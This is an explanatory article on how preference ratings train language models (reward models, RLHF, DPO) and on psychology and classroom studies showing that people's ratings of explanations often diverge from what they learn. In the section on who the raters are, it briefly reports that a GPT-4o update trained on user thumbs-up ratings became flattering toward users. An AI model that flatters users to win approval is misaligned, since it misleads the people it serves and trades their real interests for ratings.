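# The gap between answers people like and answers that teach, and what it means for preference training

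## How are ratings used to train a model, and what counts as learning?

Ratings partly shape how language models such as those behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude behave. In preference training, people or other models compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers then adjust the model to give more answers like those picked. Many students now study with such models, and whether this training makes a model a better or worse teacher depends on how closely the ratings reflect what students learn.

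Suppose a student asks a model to solve 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5. The model could give a full solution, multiplying out the bracket to get 3x − 12 = 2x + 5, subtracting 2x from both sides, adding 12 to get x = 17, and checking the result. Each step would be on its own line with a short reason beside it. The model could instead give a hint, such as "The bracket is in the way. What does the equation look like once you multiply it out?"

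Most raters would probably prefer the full solution, because it is correct, complete and what the student wanted. It is less clear which answer would leave the student able to solve 5(x + 2) = 3x + 16 alone the next day. The hint makes the student do a step that the next problem also requires. But a student who has never multiplied out a bracket may get nothing from the hint and learn more from reading the solution.

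Google's LearnLM Team (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning*, found a similar split when it compared models as tutors. In the study, 189 educators played students and talked to two models in turn, without knowing which was which. A pool of 206 educators and specialists in teaching then read the conversations. The role-players rated Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT-4o equally at helping them reach their learning goals, while the readers preferred Gemini. One educator wrote of ChatGPT-4o, "As a lazy student, I'd have loved it", but added that it was no good at all as a tutor. Nobody took a test, so neither group's judgments show which model taught more, and the team leaves that question open.

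### From choices to scores

Developers start with a model that can already follow instructions, have it answer a prompt twice, and show both answers to a rater. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual rating interfaces. Some use a five-point scale from strongly preferring answer A to strongly preferring answer B, with a tie in the middle. An early one at Anthropic had eight points, which ruled out ties, though the researchers still reduced each rating to a win or loss before training. Because the rater only compares the two answers, the preferred one may still be wrong.

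The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, turns these wins and losses into scores. It gives each answer a score *r* and sets the probability that a rater prefers A to B at

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Suppose 100 raters see the algebra pair and 73 pick the full solution. The odds are 73 to 27, or about 2.7 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1, so the full solution scores about one point more than the hint. The formula contains only the difference between the scores, so they might be 1 and 0, or 6 and 5. A difference of zero means an even split, and a difference of two means 88% of raters pick the higher-scoring answer.

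Scores also let us predict the results of comparisons that no rater has made. Google's team fitted the same model to its readers' judgments of which tutor taught better. Excluding ties, Gemini 2.5 Pro won 81.8% of its match-ups with GPT-4o and 61.0% of those with ChatGPT-4o. Those rates correspond to score differences of about 1.5 and 0.45. ChatGPT-4o therefore scores about 1.05 points above GPT-4o, which implies that it would win about 74% of match-ups between them.

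Raters can judge only a small share of the answers a model might give, so developers train a reward model to predict their choices. This is usually a language model with an added layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and an answer. For each comparison the training minimises the loss

$$-\log \sigma\,(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

where σ is the S-shaped function in the formula above. In the algebra case, a reward model that scores both answers equally has an average loss of 0.69. With the full solution one point ahead, each of the 73 raters who chose it adds a loss of 0.31 and each of the other 27 adds 1.31, for an average of 0.58. With a lead of two points the average climbs back to 0.67, because the 27 dissenters now cost too much. Training settles near one.

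This calculation doesn't use the reasons behind the 73 choices. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, says more generally that the score represents whatever features of an answer the annotator went by, and that the reward model is a proxy rather than a measuring device. If raters went by completeness and neat layout, the reward model has learned to score those qualities.

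### From scores to a changed model

In the reinforcement learning stage the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, give the exact solution to this trade-off:

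$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the trained model gives answer *y* to prompt *x*, π_ref is the same probability for the starting model, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose the starting model gives the full solution and the hint equally often, and the full solution's score is higher by one. With β = 1, the trained model gives the full solution 73% of the time, which matches the share of raters who prefer it. With β = 0.5 the figure is 88%, and with β = 0.1 the model gives the full solution practically always. Training can thus turn a modest majority preference among raters into nearly uniform behavior in the model, and can amplify a flaw in the ratings in the same way.

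Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, reaches the same goal by a shorter route. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, rearranged the solution above so that the score becomes β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term is the same for both answers and cancels when one subtracts their scores. Putting the result into the reward-model loss gives a loss for the language model itself:

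$$-\log \sigma\,(s_{\text{chosen}} - s_{\text{rejected}}), \qquad s = \beta \log \frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$$

where *s* compares the probability that the model in training gives an answer with the probability that the starting model gives it. Each update makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and the update is larger where the model's current ranking disagrees with the rater's. Developers no longer need a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning loop. They still need the raters' choices, and whatever those choices miss, DPO misses too.

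### Who the raters are

Lambert writes that professional workforces produce the preference data for the most popular models, and that in 2026 one human comparison costs about a dollar or more, sometimes over ten. In its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic lists "preference selection" among the tasks of the crowd workers it engages through data platforms.

Users also rate answers, mostly with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that added these ratings to the reward. The company believes that this and other changes helped make the model flatter its users, and it began to withdraw the update three days later. In an earlier statement, reproduced in the post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) on its forum, OpenAI blamed too much attention to "short-term feedback".

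Raters can also judge teaching specifically. In *LearnLM* (2024), Google's LearnLM Team observes that developers tune today's systems to present information, whereas a human tutor would engage the student. The team began each conversation with a written teaching instruction, such as not to give away the answer, and had raters label how well the model's replies followed it. The team then used those labels to train a reward model. The labels record whether an answer follows a teaching method, which is closer to the goal than general appeal, but their value still depends on whether the method works for the particular student.

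The cheapest rater is another model. Lambert puts the price of one AI judgement at under a cent and offers the rule of thumb that human ratings are noisy but have little systematic bias, while AI ratings are consistent but more biased. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a model reads two answers and a written principle, then picks the answer that fits the principle better. A model in this role isn't learning algebra from the answers, so it can at best predict how well they would teach someone else.

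Most of these raters judge answers as soon as they have read them. In the interfaces Lambert describes, raters do not return a week later to solve a similar equation without seeing the answer. Such a test would be pointless for many raters anyway, because they can already solve linear equations and have nothing to learn from the full solution or the hint.

### Learning and performance

Psychologists distinguish learning from performance, which is what one can observe during instruction. For Schmidt and Bjork (1992), one way of practising produces more learning than another only if the difference lasts over time or remains once the special conditions of practice are removed. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) reviews the evidence for this distinction. It measures learning by long-term retention and transfer, and concludes that performance is often an unreliable guide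 to learning. Bjork (1999) warned that learners themselves can be fooled by how well they do during training.

Assisted performance is how well a student does with help at hand. A student who copies each line of the full solution and arrives at x = 17 has performed perfectly but may not have learned anything. Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the business school, describes an experiment that separates assisted performance from learning. Researchers at Wharton and Penn studied nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey as they practiced mathematics. One group used a chat interface much like ordinary ChatGPT, another used a version with teacher input that guided students with hints, and a control group worked with the usual materials.

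PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that during practice, students with the plain chatbot scored 48% higher than the control group, and students with the hint version scored 127% higher. On a later exam without AI, the plain-chatbot group scored 17% lower than the control group, while the hint group did about as well as the control group. The hints prevented a loss but produced no detectable gain on the exam, despite the much higher practice scores.

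Retention is what a student still knows after a delay. For example, a student who solves 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5 on Monday shows retention by solving an equation of the same form two weeks later. Transfer is success on problems that differ from those studied. The same student shows transfer by working out at what usage two phone plans cost the same, if one charges 5 euros a month plus 2 euros per gigabyte and the other charges 3 euros per gigabyte with no monthly fee. An answer that teaches a routine but not the reason for it might lead to good retention and poor transfer.

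Researchers often compare results across tests by expressing them in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. They divide the difference between two groups' averages by the SD. If a class that studied with hints averages 65 points, a class that studied with full solutions averages 60, and the SD is 20, the effect is 5/20 = 0.25 SD. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of this size would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. One extra mark on a short quiz with an SD of four marks is also an effect of 0.25 SD. The 17% from Turkey is a relative change in scores, so readers can't compare it with an effect in SD without knowing the spread.

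### How ratings could relate to learning

Fluency is how easy something is to take in, for example because of clear wording, smooth delivery or tidy layout. The full algebra solution is more fluent than the hint, which leaves the student work to do. Perceived learning is how much people believe they have learned. A student who reads the solution and reports having learned "a lot" is stating perceived learning, and one who predicts solving eight out of ten such equations next week is making a judgement of learning. Actual learning is measured by how many the student then solves unaided. Fluency can raise perceived learning without raising actual learning, partly because people take ease of reading as a sign that they know the material.

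A rater's choice between two answers does not always show which one they think would teach them more. A rater with homework due in ten minutes may choose the full solution even though they know it won't teach them much.

Researchers can measure how closely raters' choices match actual learning. Suppose they take 100 pairs of answers, record which answer in each pair raters prefer, and then test students to find out which one taught more. If the preferred answer taught more in 60 of the pairs, ratings would be weakly related to learning, and training on them would still improve the teaching on average, though with many errors. If it taught more in 50, ratings would be unrelated to learning, so training would shape tone, length and layout, and any effect on teaching would be due to chance. If it taught more in only 35, raters would tend to prefer the answer that taught less, and the more developers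 trained the model on their ratings, the less students would learn from it.

Small studies cannot easily tell these cases apart. With 100 pairs, chance can move the count by about ten in either direction, so a count of 55 is consistent with both a weak correlation and none. A study that finds no significant correlation has therefore not shown that the correlation is zero.

Results can also seem to conflict when they come from different comparisons. Students who rate a course highly may score better than classmates who rate it low, while the class as a whole may prefer smooth lectures to hard exercises but learn less from the lectures. These results can both be true because the first compares students and the second compares ways of teaching. Preference training depends on comparisons between answers to the same prompt. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding to the scores any amount that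 depends only on the prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the trained model. The studies most relevant to preference training therefore give similar learners different explanations of the same material, and record both which explanation people prefer and what the learners can do later on their own.

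## Why does an easy explanation feel like a good lesson?

People estimate how much of a lesson they will remember partly by how easy it was to take in. In the review *Making judgments of learning (JOLs) for oneself versus others*, Wei, Soderstrom and Meade (2025) conclude that most of the evidence suggests people infer these judgements of learning from whatever cues they have. Only some of those cues predict what they will remember. Some brain-imaging results fit another explanation, that the judgements come directly from the strength of the memory.

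### Judging from cues

The psychologist Asher Koriat sorted these cues into three groups in 1997. Some belong to the material, such as print size or how closely two words in a pair are related. Others come from how someone studies, such as the number of repetitions. The rest come from the learner's experience, such as how quickly an answer comes to mind.

How easy an explanation is to follow is often a good cue to how well people will remember it. *The Effect of Instructor Fluency on Students' Perceptions of Instructors* (Carpenter, Mickes and colleagues, 2016) cites an experiment in which Rawson and Dunlosky made a text less coherent. Readers felt less sure they would remember it, and they did remember less. Similarly, an algebra solution with a missing step is harder to follow and less useful to a beginner. The cue fails when something changes how easy the material is to take in but not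 how well people remember it.

Larger print can make people more confident that they will remember a word without improving their recall. In *Perceptual Fluency Affects Judgments of Learning Non-analytically and Analytically*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2020) showed 28 students in China a list of words, half in 9-point type and half in 70-point type. The students estimated their chance of recalling each word. Their estimates averaged 64 out of 100 for large words and 51 for small ones, but they recalled about 28% of each.

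The students recognised words in large print faster, but that speed accounted for only about 6% of the gap in their estimates. Their beliefs about memory also mattered. In a second experiment, Wang's team told one group that people remember easily read words better, and this group predicted 57 for large words and 47 for small ones. The team told another group the opposite, and that group predicted 56 for both. In a third experiment, students who believed that neither print size nor ease of reading affects memory still gave large words about four points more. Ease seems to affect estimates partly through a feeling and partly through beliefs about memory, which people can revise.

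*The Relation Between Perceived Mental Effort, Monitoring Judgments, and Learning Outcomes* (David, Biwer and colleagues, 2024) pooled studies in which learners reported how hard they had worked. Learners who reported more effort tended to judge that they had learned less (a coefficient of −0.19, where 0 means no relation). Learners who judged their learning higher tended to score higher (0.29). The indirect link from effort to results through those judgements was only −0.05. These are correlations, and hard tasks produce both more effort and lower scores, so they don't show that effort itself harms learning.

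Researchers measure the accuracy of such judgements in two ways. Calibration is the gap between prediction and score, so a student who expects 70% and gets 80% is ten points underconfident. Resolution is how well the predictions separate what the student will remember from what they will forget. The usual measure of resolution is gamma:

$$\gamma = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

To calculate gamma, researchers pair each item the student remembered with each item the student forgot. *C* is the number of pairs in which the student gave the remembered item the higher prediction, and *D* is the number in which the student gave it the lower one. Wei and colleagues cite a gamma of 0.38 for judgements made immediately after study, which means the remembered item had the higher prediction in about 69 of every 100 pairs.

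For preference training, resolution matters more than calibration, because a rater who overestimates every answer by the same amount still ranks the answers correctly. Fluency biases the comparison when one answer is more fluent than the other.

### Smooth and halting lectures

In 2013 Carpenter, Wilford, Kornell and Mullaney tested this with a 65-second lecture. They had 42 students watch a video of an instructor explaining a scientific concept. The video had two versions with the same script. In the fluent version, the instructor stood facing the camera and spoke confidently without notes. In the other, she hunched over a desk, read from notes, stumbled over words and paused awkwardly. Students predicted how much they would recall about ten minutes later, rated the instructor and their own learning, and then took a memory test.

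Students who saw the fluent version predicted higher recall than those who saw the halting version. The difference was 1.03 SD, which means the average student in the fluent group predicted more than about 85% of the halting group did. The difference in how much students felt they had learned was larger, at 1.78 SD. The fluent group rated the instructor 4.2 out of 5, while the halting group gave a rating of 1.5. Yet the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they recalled. The fluent group had predicted about twice as much as it remembered, while the halting group's predictions were close to its results.

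The second experiment, with 70 students, tested whether the false confidence would change how people study. After the video, each student received the script and could study it for as long as they liked. The fluent group did not spend significantly less time on it. They again rated the instructor higher, and again there was no significant difference in learning.

The first experiment had only about 21 students in each group, so it could have missed a real difference in recall of half a standard deviation. The video was also very short, and a halting speaker might take more than a minute to lose students' attention. In their 2016 experiments, Carpenter and colleagues therefore used a 22-minute lecture on signal detection theory, which deals with telling a signal from noise. Students heard the instructor over animated slides but did not see her, and only her voice differed between the versions.

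| Time of test | Predicted score (fluent / halting) | Felt learning, 1 to 5 (fluent / halting) | Test score (fluent / halting) |
|---|---|---|---|
| About a minute later | 62% / 62% | 2.78 / 2.62 | 66% / 65% |
| 10 minutes later | 44% / 48% | 2.30 / 2.22 | 56% / 62% |
| One day later | 63% / 57% | 3.32 / 2.77 | 60% / 52% |

Students rated the fluent instructor as more effective in all three experiments, but their predictions never differed significantly between groups. Students who saw the fluent lecture felt they had learned more only in the one-day experiment, where they also scored 0.43 SD higher on the test.

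The one-day experiment may also help explain why the illusion shrank. Most students said they based their predictions on the material or their own ability. Among the 33 who said they relied heavily on the instructor, only those given the fluent version overestimated their scores. The subgroup is small, but the result suggests that people can separate a speaker's polish from the content when they have other information to judge by. This may be harder with a written answer, where the wording and the content arrive together.

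Later studies disagree about actual learning. *Instructor fluency leads to higher confidence in learning, but not better learning* (Toftness, Carpenter and colleagues, 2018) used a 31-minute video in which the instructor either moved about and gestured or read from notes in a monotone. Students felt they had learned more from the lively version, but scored no differently on an immediate test or one a day later. *The Impact of Lecture Fluency and Technology Fluency on Students’ Online Learning* (Witherby and Carpenter, 2022) found the same pattern when students watched the signal-detection lecture on their own computers. Poor picture quality affected neither how much students felt they had learned nor their test scores.

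By contrast, Wilford, Kurpad and colleagues (2020), in *Lecturer fluency can impact students' judgments of learning and actual learning performance*, found that fluent lecturing can help students learn. In three experiments, students watched a video, predicted their recall, wrote down what they remembered, and then repeated the process with a second video. Fluent lecturers generally raised the predictions, and they also raised recall. Wilford, an author of the 2013 study, and her colleagues had set out to replicate it.

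The experiments suggest that fluent delivery raises people's opinion of a lesson more reliably than it raises their learning. Students did not learn significantly more from the halting lecturer in any of them. Choosing the fluent version would not have hurt their learning and might have helped a little. The risk is that people may prefer a smooth answer with a weaker explanation to a clumsy answer with a better one. These experiments used the same script for both deliveries, so they do not show how often that happens.

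### Does hard-to-read text help?

If ease can make people overconfident, a little difficulty might make them concentrate. Diemand-Yauman, Oppenheimer and Vaughan reported in 2011 that students remembered more from text in hard-to-read fonts, both in the laboratory and in classrooms. The proposed explanation was that feeling difficulty makes people switch from quick, intuitive thinking to slower, more careful thinking. Cognitive load theory predicts the opposite because working memory is limited, so effort spent deciphering letters is not available for understanding the content.

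*Null Effects of Perceptual Disfluency on Learning Outcomes* (Xie, Zhou and Liu, 2018) combined 25 articles covering 3,135 participants. Most of the studies changed the font of a text, and a few changed the quality of recorded speech. Making material harder to read or hear changed recall by −0.01 SD (95% CI −0.13 to 0.11) and transfer by 0.03 SD (95% CI −0.19 to 0.24). But it lowered participants' judgements of their own learning by 0.43 SD and, where they could set their own pace, lengthened study time by 0.52 SD.

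On average, when material is harder to read, people feel less sure of themselves, take longer, and remember about the same amount. Results varied between studies by more than chance would produce, so a particular font might help or hurt in some settings. Xie's team checked thirteen features of the studies, including prior knowledge, subject and the delay before the test, and none explained the variation in recall. There was a hint of slight harm among adults who could not control the pace, but only in an exploratory analysis.

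The meta-analysis includes the 2013 and 2016 lecture experiments, so it isn't fully independent of them. It had only eight estimates each for transfer and judgements of learning. Its pooled results for recall do not support using hard-to-read fonts as an aid to memory, though Wei and colleagues still list them as one, citing the 2011 paper. A developer would have no reason to expect students to learn more from a model's answers if they were made harder to read.

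### When the better method feels worse

Ratings could do more damage if people gave higher ratings to the method that taught them less. Students in a physics experiment at Harvard rated active classes lower even though they learned more from them, and memory researchers have found similar reversals with self-testing and mixed practice.

Roediger and Karpicke (2006), in *Test-Enhanced Learning*, compared self-testing with rereading. In their first experiment, 120 students studied two short passages for seven minutes each. They then spent another seven minutes on each, rereading one and writing down all they could remember of the other, without seeing the text or getting feedback. Five minutes later, the students recalled 81% of the passage they had reread and 75% of the one they had tested themselves on. Students who came back after two days recalled more of the self-tested passage than the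 reread one (68% versus 54%), as did those who came back after a week (56% versus 42%).

The second experiment, with 180 students, added predictions. Each student worked on one passage for four periods, then rated on a seven-point scale how well they would remember it in a week.

| What students did | Predicted memory (1 to 7) | Recall after 5 minutes | Recall after a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studied four times | 4.8 | 83% | 40% |
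| Studied three times, tested themselves once | 4.2 | 78% | 56% |
| Studied once, tested themselves three times | 4.0 | 71% | 61% |

The group that only studied was the most confident and, a week later, remembered the least. It had read the passage about 14 times on average, against 3.4 times for the group that took three tests. Recall in the two groups differed by 1.26 standard deviations. Extra time might explain part of that difference, because each test lasted ten minutes and each study period only five. But the first experiment gave both methods seven minutes, and testing still led to better recall after a delay.

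Students were asked to predict how well they would remember the passage in a week, but their predictions fell in the same order as recall after five minutes. The students who only studied also found the passage less interesting than the others did, perhaps because they were bored with it. If Roediger and Karpicke had asked which session students enjoyed more, the ratings might have favoured testing. How much students think they learned from a lesson may not match how much they liked it.

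Each of these students tried only one method, so none of them compared the two. Kornell and Bjork (2008), in *Learning Concepts and Categories*, asked students for a comparison. They showed 120 students 72 landscapes by 12 painters, each for three seconds with the painter's name below. For half the painters, they showed all six pictures one after another, which psychologists call blocked or massed study. They mixed together the pictures by the other six painters. The students then saw new paintings by the same artists and had to name the painter of each one.

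In the first round of Kornell and Bjork's test, students correctly named 61% of the artists they had studied mixed together and 35% of those they had studied in blocks. The researchers had expected blocking to work better, since seeing an artist's pictures in a row makes it easier to notice what they share. After the full test, the researchers explained the two methods and asked students which had helped more. Mixing had worked better for 78% of the students, but 78% said blocking was as good or better.

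The students made these judgements after the test, so they had already had a chance to notice their results. But they probably couldn't connect the results with the method. When the researchers asked 28 of them how they had studied each artist, their answers were no better than chance for the artists they had seen in blocks. They seem to have judged from how the study session had felt. In a further experiment with 80 students, mixing again produced better results, but 64 of the 72 students who picked one method as better chose blocking.

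Habit might explain this preference, since schools usually teach one topic at a time. Krasnoff and Overkott (2022), in *Why do people overestimate the effectiveness of blocked learning?*, tested that idea by having people memorise the colours of objects shown in short series. In a blocked series every object was a shade of one colour, such as green, while in a mixed series each object had a different colour. People predicted that they would remember the blocked series better, and at first they did, but on the final test they remembered the mixed series better.

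Krasnoff and Overkott then grouped the objects by type instead of by colour. This was still blocked study, but it did not improve immediate memory, and people no longer predicted that it would help. If the preference came from habit alone, it should have appeared in both cases. People therefore seem to judge a method by how well they are doing at the time. Reading a full solution may have a similar effect, because every step is fresh in the reader's mind for a few minutes.

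### When is difficulty useful?

In 1994 Robert Bjork called difficulties of this kind "desirable" because they improve what people remember later, even though they slow people down or lower their performance during study. For example, someone who has to fill in the missing letters in "aff_ct_v_" tends to remember the word better than someone who reads "affective" in full.

Whether a difficulty helps people learn appears to depend on what the extra effort goes into. Completing a word means retrieving it from memory, which the later test also requires. Self-testing gives practice in retrieval too, and mixing painters gives practice in telling them apart. A hard-to-read font also slows readers down, but it mostly gives practice in deciphering letters, so slowness can't be what makes a difficulty useful. Cognitive load theory also distinguishes effort that contributes to learning from effort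 that only makes up for poor presentation.

Whether a difficulty helps also depends on the material. According to *Effects of interleaved and blocked study on delayed test of category learning* (Carvalho and Goldstone, 2014), mixing categories during study helps most when people easily confuse them, because it places their differences side by side. Studying one category at a time makes it easier to see what its members have in common. A student who confuses two types of equation would probably benefit from alternating between them, while one who hasn't yet grasped what makes an equation linear might do better with several linear examples in a row.

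The learner must also be able to overcome the difficulty. Roediger and Karpicke's students recalled about 70% of the passage on their practice tests. Students who recalled almost nothing and got no feedback would probably have gained more from rereading it. For the same reason, the algebra hint doesn't help a student who has never multiplied out a bracket.

The timing of the test also matters. Rereading worked better for a test after five minutes, so a student with an exam that soon would be right to reread. A rater who doesn't know who will use an answer, or when they will need what they learned, can't tell whether its difficulty is desirable.

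### Finding out by trying

People judge their learning much more accurately after they have tried to use it. Wei and colleagues cite an experiment by Nelson and Dunlosky in which learners judged their learning either immediately or after a short delay. With the delay, gamma, which measures how well the judgements predict which items are later recalled, rose from 0.38 to 0.90. That is a rise from about 69 correctly ordered pairs of items in 100 to about 95. The most widely accepted explanation is that, after a delay, people try to recall the answer and judge by whether they can. Immediately after study the answer is still in mind, so they learn little from the attempt.

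People can also overestimate how well they understand something. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), Rozenblit and Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then to write out, step by step, how some of them work. After trying, people lowered their ratings. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth and found it weaker for facts and procedures, perhaps because people can more easily tell whether they know a capital city or a recipe. A reader who has followed a clear explanation may feel able to give it themselves, and will only find out that they can't when they try.

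### Judging for someone else

Paid raters usually judge an answer on behalf of someone else, often without having learned anything from it themselves. Psychologists have studied how people judge others' learning much less than how they judge their own, but Wei and colleagues have reviewed the existing work.

People judging someone else's learning are usually more accurate than chance but less accurate than the learner. Tullis and Fraundorf found this when people predicted how well others would remember pairs of words. The judges relied mostly on how closely the words were related, which is a sensible cue. Accuracy falls when judges have less information. Helm and Growns had people predict which faces another person would recognise, and they did no better than chance.

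People also apply the same mistaken theories about memory to others as to themselves. For example, they expect others to remember large print better than small print. In a study by Koriat and colleagues, people who each predicted recall after a single delay gave about the same estimate for a week as for ten minutes, whether they were judging themselves or someone else. Only people who judged several delays allowed for forgetting. A rater who picks the better of two answers has even less reason to consider what a reader will remember a week later.

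Judges who know little about a learner tend to expect too much of them. Miller and Geraci had learners study word pairs, predict their scores, and then try to recall a tenth of the pairs. After this attempt, the learners lowered their predictions and became more accurate. Judges saw both the original predictions and the results of the attempt, but still overestimated the learners' scores. Tirso and Geraci suggest that people think well of others when they know little about them, since judges were much less generous towards learners they found unlikeable. Such optimism would affect a rater's choice between two answers only if it favoured one of them, for example if the rater assumed that a beginner could follow a dense solution.

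A judge's own experience affects how they read the evidence. Koriat and Ackerman showed people a video of a student who spent longer on some words than on others. Viewers who had not studied the words thought that more time meant better learning. Those who had studied them first thought it meant the words were hard, as learners do when judging themselves. Expertise can also mislead, because people who know a subject tend to assume that others know it. An expert may fill in a step that a solution skips without noticing that it is missing.

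The most helpful information for judging someone's learning is evidence of what they can do. Vesonder and Voss compared people who heard a learner's answers during a memory test with others who heard only noise. After the first round, those who heard the answers predicted the learner's later recall about as well as the learner did, and better than those who heard noise. Several meta-analyses find that teachers also judge their own students fairly accurately on average, largely because they draw on earlier test results. Accuracy varies widely between teachers, and a student's behaviour or apparent interest can mislead them.

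A teacher who rates two answers for an unknown student has no earlier results to draw on. The teacher also has to predict which explanation will teach more, while most of this research is about predicting which items a learner will remember or which students will do well. No study in the review had people choose between two explanations and then tested what learners gained from each. The review gives reasons to expect raters to make mistakes, but we can't tell from it how often they would choose the answer that teaches less.

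## Do students' ratings track what they learn in real courses?

Some classroom experiments resemble preference training more closely than word-list studies do. In these experiments, researchers have the same material taught in two ways, ask students to rate each lesson, and then test them. In the best known, the Harvard physics experiment mentioned earlier, students gave higher ratings to the lesson that taught them less, but students in a very similar trial at a medical school gave higher ratings to the lesson that taught them more.

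### Physics at Harvard

Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, ran their experiment in two introductory mechanics courses. In the twelfth week of each course, they randomly split the students between two rooms, each with an instructor the students hadn't had before. For a class on static equilibrium, one instructor lectured and the other taught an "active" class. For the next class, on fluids, the instructors swapped methods, so each of the 149 students who completed the study had one lecture and one active class from the same instructor.

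The slides, handouts and sample problems were the same in both rooms. In the lecture, the instructor solved each problem as smoothly as possible while students filled in their handouts. In the active class, students first tried the problem in small groups while the instructor walked around asking questions and helping, then presented the same solution. Each problem took about ten minutes, according to TheScienceBreaker, a website that publishes short accounts of research. Students in the lecture listened to an explanation for the whole time, while those in the active class worked for about five minutes and listened for five.

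The active class still gave students the solution, so its equivalent in the algebra example is having the student try the equation before seeing the full solution, rather than giving only a hint.

At the end of each class, students rated how much they agreed that they had enjoyed the lecture, felt they had learned a great deal, found the instructor effective, and wanted all their physics courses to be like it. The wording of these four statements appears in The Hechinger Report, an education news site. The researchers combined the answers into a "feeling of learning" score, which mixes perceived learning with liking. Students then took a 12-question multiple-choice test. One researcher had written the test from a list of learning objectives without seeing the slides, and the instructors did not see the test.

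Students scored 0.46 SD higher after the active class than after the lecture, but their feeling of learning was 0.56 SD lower. If both measures follow a bell curve, the average student after the active class would outscore about 68% of students after the lecture, but report a weaker feeling of learning than about 71% of them. Students rated the lecture higher on all four statements, for both topics. The statement about having learned a great deal gives almost the same result on its own, so students believed the lecture had taught them more, as well as enjoying it more.

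Anyone who chose between the two methods by students' ratings would have chosen the one that taught less. In Harvard Gazette's *Lessons in learning*, Deslauriers describes learning and the feeling of learning as "strongly anticorrelated". That is true of the two methods, but it does not mean that the students who felt they had learned most scored lowest. Feelings of learning and test scores agreed better among students who already knew more physics.

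Students took the test right after class, so the experiment did not measure retention. Self-testing helped Roediger and Karpicke's students only after a delay, and the active class's lead might likewise have grown after a week. Deslauriers and McCarty also taught the classes themselves, The Hechinger Report notes, and Deslauriers already advocated active teaching. Their enthusiasm may have made the active classes better than usual, though it would hardly explain why students rated those classes lower.

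### Why the lecture felt better

Deslauriers and colleagues interviewed 17 of the students afterwards. Fifteen found the active class disjointed compared with the lecture, and 14 mentioned the interruptions each time the class moved from group work to the instructor's explanation. Fourteen described frustration or confusion, and ten worried that nobody would correct their mistakes. None complained about working in groups. All but one found the lecture more enjoyable and easier to follow.

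These answers fit the research on fluency. Students who agreed that the instructor was effective also reported a feeling of learning about half a standard deviation higher. Once the analysis controlled for that answer, the teaching method made no further difference to the feeling of learning. The researchers treat the answer as a measure of fluency, because students said in further interviews that "effective" meant clear, well organised and smooth. This is weaker evidence than the interviews about the classes themselves, because a student who liked a class for any reason would probably agree both that the instructor was effective and that they had learned a lot.

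The researchers then tried warning students in advance. Near the start of another physics course taught with the same active method, the instructor gave a 20-minute talk that presented the evidence for active learning, including the Harvard result, and explained that a smooth class can create a false feeling of learning. At the end of the semester, over 65% of students said their view of how well active learning works had improved, and 75% said the talk had helped them feel more favourable towards it.

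The study had no comparison group without the talk, and students may come to value active classes on their own, as the researchers expect. It is also unclear whether the talk made students better judges of their own learning. A student who now believes that effort is a sign of learning might give a high rating to any hard class, even a badly taught one. The researchers also suggest holding an exam early in the course, which would at least show students how much they had learned.

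### Medical students preferred the active session

Boedeker, Schlingmann and colleagues (2024), in *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, used nearly the same design at Baylor College of Medicine in Texas. They randomly divided 146 second-year students into two groups. One group had a lecture on the first day and an active session on the second, and the other had them in the opposite order. The topics were hypertension and reading electrocardiograms.

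Both versions used the same slides, patient cases and multiple-choice questions. In the lecture, the instructor talked through the possible answers to each question. In the active session, teams of four to six students had a minute or two to choose an answer before the instructor explained it. The survey used the same four statements as at Harvard, slightly reworded. Three teachers who had not seen the lesson materials wrote the test.

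| | Harvard physics | Baylor medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 149 undergraduates | 146 second-year medical students |
| Work before each explanation | About 5 minutes on a problem | 1 to 2 minutes on a multiple-choice question |
| Usual teaching | Lectures with some quizzes | Passive lectures, plus team-based learning in the first year |
| Test score, active minus lecture | +0.46 SD | +0.27 SD |
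| Feeling of learning, active minus lecture | −0.56 SD | +0.56 SD |

Boedeker's team suggests the difference may arise because medical students, who have already completed a degree and a year of medical school, judge their own learning better. The trial's results give some reason to doubt this. Students with first-year grades in the upper half felt they had learned much more from the active session (0.48 SD), but scored only 0.05 SD higher on the test, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The lower half's test gain was 0.43 SD larger, yet their feeling of learning did not rise significantly more.

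The medical students' ratings therefore favoured the better method, but those who gained little from it liked it about as much as those who gained a lot. The 12-question test may have missed some improvement among the strongest students. Even so, students may have preferred the better method because they enjoyed the discussions, rather than because they could tell how much they had learned.

Unfamiliarity is another possible explanation, since the Harvard students had little experience of classes built around group work. Deslauriers and colleagues doubt that novelty alone explains their result. They point out that the pure lecture was also a change, because the usual course included some quizzes and group activities, and that students would probably welcome a personal tutor even if they had never had one. But removing quizzes from a lecture is a smaller change than spending half the class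 on group problems.

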